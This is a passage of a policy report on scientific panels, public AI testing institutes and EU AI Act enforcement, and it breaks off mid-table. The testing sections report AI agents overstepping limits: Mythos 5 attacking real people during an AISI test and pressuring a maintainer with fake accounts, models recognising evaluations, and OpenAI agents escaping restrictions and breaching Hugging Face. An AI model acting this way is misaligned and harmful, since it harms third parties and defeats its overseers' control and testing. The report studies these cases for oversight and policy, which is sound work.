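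The gap matters because many governments have no other experts to consult. The Panel's members found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. A British minister can compare the Panel's findings with those of AISI, but most other governments have no similar institute.

Appointing more company researchers would help the Panel judge which results to believe and which experiments to ask for. But an employee is unlikely to be free to share confidential test results with 39 people from outside the company, so the Panel would still lack much of the evidence it needs. A developer's engineers can already explain their work in the Panel's informal consultations without having a say in the text, although the company would probably decide who came and what they could discuss.

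Dependence on companies affects the Panel's evidence as well as its membership. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel's members criticise developers for assessing their own systems, yet base many of their claims about capabilities on evidence from those developers and groups close to them. For some of these claims no other evidence exists, but the members could still have stated for each claim whether an outsider had reproduced the result.

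Experts cannot yet answer some of the questions policymakers have. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and assigning a probability to each, which works because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Frontier models can do too many things in too many settings for such a list, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. Even a panel of the best-informed engineers would therefore have no accepted way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

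### Accusations of bias in both directions

Critics have accused consensus bodies of understating risk, and they have accused the AI panels of exaggerating it.

The evidence for understatement comes mainly from climate science. Bommasani, citing Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) and Patt (1999), explains that authors most easily agree on expected outcomes for which they have numerical estimates, so seeking consensus can lead them to play down or omit more extreme possibilities. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets because the IPCC found too little published research to estimate them.

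The IPCC disclosed the omission in its summary, but a hurried reader would have remembered 59 centimetres without realising that the true figure might be higher. The case shows how consensus can hide an extreme outcome, but not that the IPCC generally understates risk. The IPCC also limits the problem by letting its authors describe competing interpretations when they cannot agree.

AI panels have so far shown little sign of this fault, though they should be more prone to it because, as Bommasani points out, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The UN Panel's members agreed to write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their rules may have helped, because a member who doubts one sentence can accept the report without endorsing that sentence, and so has less reason to insist on weakening it.

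Tucker and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the preliminary report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. They say this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They object that the Panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. They also fear that dismissing existing laws as unfit for frontier models will encourage governments to improvise. Their example is the American order of June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days.

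The report only partly supports the complaint. Its executive summary begins the discussion of risks with child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and the effect of chatbots on mental health, and turns to catastrophe later. Only the first of the two thematic briefs was about loss of control, and the members had a real case to examine because the Hugging Face incident had just happened. The press release on that brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the members do not predict a severe loss of control. But it also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and many officials will have read only the press release.

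Salvaggio connects the alleged tilt to the Panel's definition of AI. He traces the definition to 2019, when the OECD wrote of systems with "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act still describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but the UN Panel left out that phrase too. Salvaggio thinks the resulting definition reflects Bengio's concern with systems that act in ways their designers did not expect, and that such warnings serve as free advertising for the companies.

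Bengio's influence cannot explain the whole trend, because the OECD made its change more than two years before the Panel first met. A definition of AI also does not settle who is responsible for it. The AI Act's definition does not mention developers, but the Act separately defines "providers" and imposes duties on them. Salvaggio is more convincing when he warns that other bodies may copy the Panel's wording without adding a clause on who is responsible.

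Readers cannot settle either accusation from what the Panel has published, because they can't see how opinion among the 40 members was divided. If 35 members thought a severe loss of control plausible within ten years and five thought it absurd, a minister would want to know that, and whether the five were the ones who worked for companies. Tucker and colleagues recommend setting out competing views with the evidence for each, and using fixed terms for confidence as the IPCC does. Publishing anonymous estimates from every member would also show how many held each view, without requiring anyone to dissent in public.

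### Should a research conference lead instead?

Bommasani proposes that AI researchers build consensus at NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He divides the work of informing policy into producing evidence, synthesising it, and establishing what scientists agree on. Researchers already produce evidence on a huge scale, and he considers the Safety Report the best example of synthesis. He could find no established process for determining what scientists agree on, though he wrote before the UN had formed its Panel.

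He suggests starting with cheap pilots. A standing group would work on disputed questions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. Organisers could create a special track for policy papers, hold debates on subjects where researchers disagree, and survey participants before and after the event. His first two topics, both narrow and technical, are which tests of a model deserve trust and what should decide whether a law covers a model. On the second, some researchers favour thresholds based on training compute, others think compute is a poor guide to risk, and still others would use it only alongside other measures.

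Bommasani expects two objections. Some colleagues will say that policy is none of NeurIPS's business. He replies that the conference already accepts policy papers and that the questions he has in mind depend on scientific expertise. Others will say that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people with opposing views of the future can still agree on better ways to measure things.

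The proposal does well on credibility among scientists and poorly on the rest of the test. Governments would have no part in the process and no obligation to consider its conclusions. Computer scientists would dominate, although many of the disputed questions concern economics, law or the lives of people who never attend such conferences. The ties to industry are also closer than at the UN. Bommasani acknowledges that companies help fund the conference, send many of its participants and are represented in its leadership. He believes the organisers could manage this much as they handle conflicts of interest in peer review. But it would be harder to find people without a conflict to judge a rule on compute thresholds than to judge a single paper, because the rule would affect every frontier developer at once.

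Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts to form a consensus can fragment opinion, which is a reason not to set up a rival now that the UN Panel exists. The surveys are the part most worth keeping. The NeurIPS organisers could ask thousands of researchers the same questions every year, record whether each respondent works for a developer, and pass the results to the UN Panel and the Safety Report. They could begin with a single questionnaire, which would need no government mandate.

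## How public institutes test AI models

Public testing institutes run frontier models themselves, unlike the scientific panels. The institutes' researchers give a model tasks, record each step it takes, and judge whether its abilities or behavior would be dangerous outside the laboratory. An evaluation of an unreleased model usually begins with an access agreement and ends with a report to the developer, parts of which the institute may publish.

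### The British and American institutes

AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission, according to its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers. A year later it had roughly 100 technical staff and annual funding of about £66 million.

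Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI is the government's main contact for companies that volunteer for testing. It concentrates on national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also assesses models from rival countries. According to NIST (2026), CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement in international discussions. Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024, a fraction of what Britain spends on its institute.

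The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and access. Later that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. CAISI, like AISI, has no statutory right to access a developer's model, although the US government has other means of pressure, including export controls.

### What the agreement covers

AISI has announced voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In May 2026, it also announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

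METR, an American non-profit that runs similar tests, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay (METR 2026). Its staff sent the model tasks through a programming interface, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview. METR recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This process lets a company correct mistakes and protect secrets, but readers cannot tell what else it changed. A public institute could instead accept written comments and publish them beside its own text.

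The most important term is the level of access. Safeguards here are the filters and trained refusals that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Weights are the numbers that a developer sets through training and that make up the model.

| Access | What testers can find out | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product responds to ordinary users and to attempts at misuse | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
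| Safeguards switched off | How much the model is able to do | Whether the safeguards would hold in public use |
| Internal reasoning | How the model plans, from the text it writes before it acts or answers | Any thinking that the model does not write down |
| Weights | What happens inside the model, and whether retraining brings out hidden abilities | How the developer's complete product behaves, with its tools and monitoring |

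To judge both a model's abilities and its protections, testers need to test it without safeguards and then with them. Sharing the model's weights is the riskiest way for developers to provide access, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model without safeguards.

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, and an institute can test those models without asking anyone. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, this way in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. That month AISI also reported that recent open models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that relied on published weights would therefore learn of a new danger months after a company first built a model that posed it.

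### Two OpenAI models on AISI's hardest network

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In AISI's tests, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. A later version succeeded in six of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough measure, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

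AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had left a weak path for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that they left none in Zero Energy because they wanted to know whether a model could find its own way into a network that followed good security practice.

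AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. It also tested two older OpenAI models. The results below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
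| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this network, which implies a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

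The time limit mattered as much as the number of runs. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. In separate research, AISI found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The same model could therefore look much safer if the institute testing it had a small budget or the developer allowed only a short test.

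The results come from a single network with no security staff defending it, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results also do not show how the models perform in public use, with safeguards on. The results are strong evidence that the models can plan and carry out a long attack alone, but weaker evidence that a criminal could use them to break into a well-guarded company.

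AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a general goal, or that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model, about two weeks before AISI published its results. The NCSC responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their defences, while the decision to release remained with OpenAI.

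AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. Now that two models succeed every time, AISI needs a harder network to tell how much better the next one is.

Other tests examine a model's protections or its conduct. In February 2026 AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, published an automated method for getting round the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Tests of conduct are at an earlier stage. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that testers have to establish whether a model will misbehave, not only whether it could. Completing a hacking task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that behaves well in a hundred simulated offices might still behave badly in a real one.

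### The July 2026 testing incident

A hacking test at AISI went wrong in July 2026 and reached people outside the test. AISI had asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and ran them without their usual safeguards against hacking.

Some of the agents targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* counts individual attacks instead and attributes 17 of the 19 to Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world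 harm.

AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, published a report a week later, and paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its staff searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. They also restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the tests' design. By 1 October AISI was able to resume most testing, as it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

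AISI researchers then replayed the test in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

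Other testers besides AISI have also lost control of experiments. Anthropic found four cases in which its models reached the open internet during tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic explained that the partner had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

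These cases are a good reason to supervise the testers. AISI reported its failure quickly and in detail, and the NCSC helped it improve its security. But AISI also investigated its own conduct and itself announced that it could resume. A government could require a separate security body to approve any test that combines a highly capable model, disabled safeguards and a live internet connection. Reviewing each run would use up scarce time in a four-day test, so the security body would do better to approve the test environment in advance.

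### The network of institutes and its joint tests

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 so that their testers could learn from one another. According to AISI (2026), its members are institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names that year. The new name reflects that members can most easily agree on how to measure a model. They have not agreed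 on what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, covering its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

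In the second exercise, which Singapore led, institutes tested two open models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the scoring varied with the language and the type of harm. The scoring varied in reliability because the language model that judged the answers did not always agree with human reviewers. Part of a gap between English and Telugu could therefore come from the translation or the scoring, and the institutes needed native speakers to distinguish these errors from a real weakness in the safeguards.

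In July 2025 the institutes tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They focused more on how to run such tests than on ranking the models, because agents are harder to compare than chatbots. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding each time it attempts a task. A laboratory that gives it one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%, while a laboratory that gives it ten attempts per task and counts any success will report about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a minister comparing them might think the laboratories had tested different agents.

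The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers without a person judging each one, and is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess AI for governments and businesses (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The members have made less progress on complete AI systems. AISI reported that they all want to test systems as well as models but have no settled method. This gap is serious because an agent with internet access and hacking tools counts as a system.

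### Why a good test may not be enough

When access is voluntary, a developer can choose which model to submit, when, and in what form, and can decline the next request. An institute that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about losing future access, even if no developer has threatened to withdraw it. Few outsiders could tell if this worry led the institute to delay a report or soften its wording.

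Some dangers also appear after testing ends. Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview only while its own staff were using the model, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute argues that tests before release remain necessary, but that control should rest mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Its argument is strongest for agents that work together for long periods, because testers can hardly reproduce such work in a few days.

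Models are also increasingly recognising tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. Anthropic used a stricter measure, examining the model's internal activity and counting only cases where the suspicion of being tested influenced a choice. It found such cases in 43% of its audit records, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

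A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and testers will then underestimate the danger. But it may also behave worse. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated its belief that the people were simulated as a reason to attack them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has written that it thinks the situation is unreal.

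More realistic tests would help, but models are good at finding clues that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent into an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's efforts to prevent it, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. Testers can also measure how much a model's behaviour changes when they run the same task with and without hints that it is a test. This requires many more runs, and so more time and money.

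### Guaranteed access and a shared service

Parliament or Congress could give institutes a legal right to test models without the developer's consent. The British government's proposal of October 2026 would go in this direction, and the European Commission already has such a power. An institute could then test models from companies that now refuse, compare all companies on the same terms and publish its results without risking future access.

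The main argument against compulsion is that a company may then give testers only what the law specifies, when they need more than a working copy of the model. METR, for example, based its judgement of Mythos 5.2 partly on what Anthropic told it, and an engineer who resents an inspection will probably explain less. A national law also has limited reach, because a developer could release its model elsewhere first. Finally, every additional copy of a model without safeguards must also be protected, as AISI's own incident showed.

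The best compromise is to set a minimum by law and leave further cooperation voluntary. The law could require developers to give notice before a release, provide the institute with a version without safeguards for a fixed period, and reply in writing to the findings. Four days might be enough for a test that the institute has already built. Access to weights and to the company's researchers could remain voluntary. The written reply would take a developer little effort, and the company would at least have to explain why it released a model after a bad result.

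Guaranteed access in Britain or the United States would still leave most countries without tests of their own. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes an emerging consensus, even among governments that regulate AI very differently, that current evaluations fall short. One remedy would be a shared international service that tests each major model once and gives the results to all its members.

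The costs of Zero Energy suggest that sharing would make economic sense, because a good test is cheap to run on another model once it exists. The network took five months to build, while the 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only about $2,000 in model use at the median price. But a single service could also repeat the same mistake everywhere. The setup error in Zero Energy is a small example, and a reason to have at least two laboratories repeat any result that governments intend to act on.

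Secrecy is the greater obstacle. A test that shows how a model could attack a power grid is dangerous, and governments are unlikely to share its details with rivals. Developers would also resist sending a model without safeguards to an organisation with dozens of member states. The service could avoid some of these problems if members wrote the tests and an institute that already had access to the models, such as AISI, ran them and returned only the scores. Kenya could then learn how well a new model's safeguards work in Kiswahili before the model's release, without receiving the model.

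To trust such scores, Kenya would need a way to check that AISI had run the test as written, perhaps by sending an observer. Kenya would also depend on AISI's access to the developer's models, so if the developer withdrew its consent, the testing for Kenya would end too.

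## The European Union's scientific panel and its power to raise alerts

In the European Union, the AI Act's panel of scientists from outside government can make a regulator examine a particular AI model by sending the European Commission a qualified alert. The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers over the developer. Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report has a similar power.

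### Who may sit on the panel

Besides raising alerts, the panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models, and helps national authorities enforce the Act. Article 68 of the Act assigns these tasks, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. The European Commission chooses up to 60 experts from the applicants for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from EU member states, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

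The Commission appointed a full panel of 60 on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Eleven members come from outside the European group, including two Americans and one Chinese researcher, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair. Bengio is also a member.

No member may work for an AI company during the term, or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. The four employees of American technology companies on the UN Panel would therefore be ineligible. Somebody still has to judge whether a contract could affect independence, for example when an expert's institute tests models for a developer. People who leave a developer can join the scientific panel immediately. Members must declare their interests, including relevant interests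 of close relatives, and the secretariat publishes the declarations.

The panel has limited independence from the Commission. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and picks the members who work on each task, while the AI Office and the Commission's in-house research service run the secretariat. In July 2026 the AI Office made one of the members, Alessandro Abate, its Lead Scientific Adviser, and the Commission still listed him as a panel member in November. One vote in 60 will rarely decide the outcome, but Abate could vote on an alert that his own office would then have to assess.

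### What it takes to send an alert

Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm, and their developers have extra duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a point of contact at the company.

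Members can start work on an alert at any time without a request from the Commission, but they need a majority of the whole panel, or 31 votes out of 60, to send it. A member who doesn't reply therefore counts against the alert, unless the panel's own rules treat silence as consent, which the regulation permits. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

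Unlike the UN Panel, the EU panel can seek access to a company's private documents. The rapporteur, the member who leads a task, may ask the Commission to demand them if 20 members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the company hands the documents over, only the rapporteur and two other members may read them. An alert would then need votes from at least 28 members who have not seen the confidential evidence and must rely on what those three tell them.

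### What the AI Office does with an alert

The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to use its powers or close the alert. It must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before acting, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Act's preamble is worded more strongly than its binding text. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", whereas Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

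The Office can also postpone its two-week deadline by asking the panel for more information. The alert then no longer counts as complete, and the two weeks begin only when the panel has supplied the information. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask. The missing information may well be in the company's files, which the panel can reach only through the Office. The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closes an alert, although the Office must give reasons for refusing to request documents.

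The Office has strong powers if it wants to act. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the Board, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A second implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, governs these evaluations. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have, including access to the model's weights. It can also make the company switch off logging so that engineers cannot watch what the testers are doing. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as testers without a further selection procedure. The company may object that a tester is not independent, and the Commission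 rules on the objection.

After a bad result, the Commission may request measures under Article 93, up to withdrawal of the model. A company that ignores such a request, refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine under Article 101. A rapporteur and two other panel members advise the Commission on these measures, but the panel has no vote on any of them.

### A dangerous model below the threshold

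The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic steps of computer arithmetic) to train it. Developers must notify the Commission of such models. If a company trained a model with half that amount and released it in Europe, university researchers might then find that it can break into the control systems of water plants without human help. The Act would have required the company to document the model and adopt a copyright policy, but not to look for dangers of this kind.

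| Step | Who decides | What could stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare an alert | Any members of the panel | Nobody outside the company has noticed the ability |
| Seek the company's own test results | 20 members, then the AI Office | The Office finds the request disproportionate, or the Commission has not appointed a rapporteur |
| Send the alert | 31 members | Members hesitate to rely on evidence they have not seen |
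| Respond to the alert | AI Office, within two weeks | The Office asks the panel for more information |
| Demand information from the company | The Commission | The company answers late or in part |
| Classify the model as a systemic risk | The Commission | The company disputes the evidence; the Act sets no deadline |
| Evaluate the model | AI Office, after consulting the Board | The Office lacks staff or suitable tests |
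| Order safeguards or withdrawal | The Commission | The company negotiates over what it will do |
| Impose a fine | The Commission | The company has at least 21 days to answer the findings, and can go to court |

A larger model would not need the classification step in the middle of the table. Article 92 allows the Office to investigate systemic risk only in models that already have systemic-risk status. It can evaluate other models only to check whether the developer is meeting its lighter duties, and only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. After an alert, the Commission can give a smaller model this status based on factors such as its test results and number of users. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

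The Commission has an emergency procedure, but it fits this case badly. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it makes a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act. A company with so few duties may not have broken any of them, so the Commission would probably have to classify the model first. If the company had published the weights, copies would remain in circulation even after a quick withdrawal.

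Without the alert power, though, a model like this might attract no official attention. The threshold is a rough filter, and it relies on developers to count their own compute (the counting rules are covered later, with inspections). The alert power corrects for the filter's main weakness by letting scientists identify a particular model as dangerous regardless of its size.

### The position in December 2026

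The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, on schedule, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The developers' duties under the Act had taken effect a year earlier. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed other parts of the law. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

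The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they give to outside testers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

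In October the Commission took up the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had escaped its test environment and explain what they had changed since. That account, from 25 November, mentions no qualified alert.

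The AI Office did not need an alert, because the incidents were front-page news and it can open a case on its own initiative. The scientists still had influence because they helped decide what to ask, which did not require a majority vote. An alert would matter more for a danger that only specialists had noticed or that officials preferred to leave alone.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened any. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

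How far these cases go may depend on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think it does not cover these escapes. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still show that the companies had failed to assess their risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the panel could send a well-founded alert about a model that a company used only in its own laboratory, and the Commission might be unable to act on it. The exemption would then matter more than any flaw in the alert procedure, because developers use their most capable models internally before they sell them.

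Staffing is also a problem, because an alert is of little use to an office that cannot test the model in question. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. The groups also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

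### Advisers who can only recommend

The Commission has had other scientific advisers for much longer. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises it on request or on its own initiative. On 16 November 2026, this group and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which is shorter and less formal than the ethics group's full opinions. The two groups recommended stronger testing for uses of AI that are highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them.

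The ethics advisers can address any subject, including gaps in the law. An alert has to concern a specific model, so the panel could not use one to object to the research exemption or the size of the AI Office. But an alert requires an official to make a decision by a deadline, while the Commission can file the joint statement without deciding anything. The statement has the advantage of being public. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for secrets, but the regulation does not mention publishing alerts or their outcomes. The public might therefore never learn of a closed alert, and the Office would face no political consequences for closing it.

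The Commission could correct this by amending its own regulation so that it must give written reasons whenever it closes an alert, and publish them once doing so no longer exposes a vulnerability. EU financial regulation has a precedent. When the European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for threats to the financial system, sends a recommendation to a government or regulator, the recipient has to act or explain why it has not. A similar rule would leave decisions about AI models with the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and the courts, but would make the scientists harder to ignore.

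### Could the United Nations copy it?

The UN could easily adopt some of the EU panel's design. The ban on company employees and the public declarations of interest would require nothing from developers. States could also let a majority of the UN Panel, 21 of its 40 members, issue a formal alert about a model.

In the EU, an alert goes to a regulator that can shut a company out of a large market. The UN has no such regulator, but states could agree that each government would reply to an international alert within a fixed time, either by acting under its own laws or by explaining publicly why it would not. States would give up much less sovereignty this way than by creating an international regulator. However, governments without an AI regulator or testing institute would have little to offer in reply, and the most important replies would come from the few countries where the developers are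 based.

Access to evidence would be harder to arrange, because nobody at the UN has the Commission's legal right to demand a company's documents. Bengio belongs to both panels, but he could not tell his UN colleagues about a confidential test result he had seen as a member of the EU panel, because its members sign a declaration of confidentiality.

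## Reporting incidents and calling governments together

The EU panel issues alerts when scientists suspect a danger, whereas an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. The duty to report usually falls on whoever is likely to learn of an incident first, which in AI tends to be the developer. A complete incident system has six steps.

1. Define. A law or treaty sets out which events people must report.
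2. Notify. The company or state responsible informs an outside body by a deadline.
3. Classify. Experts rate how serious the event is.
4. Investigate. People with access to records and staff work out the cause.
5. Share lessons. Others who could suffer the same failure learn how to avoid it.
6. Convene. If the event passes an agreed threshold, governments meet to decide on a response.

For frontier AI, US state laws and the EU's AI Act cover parts of the first two steps. When AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, almost everything else depended on goodwill.

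### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests got past their restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

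The table combines Forlini's dates with those in Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned or disclosed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
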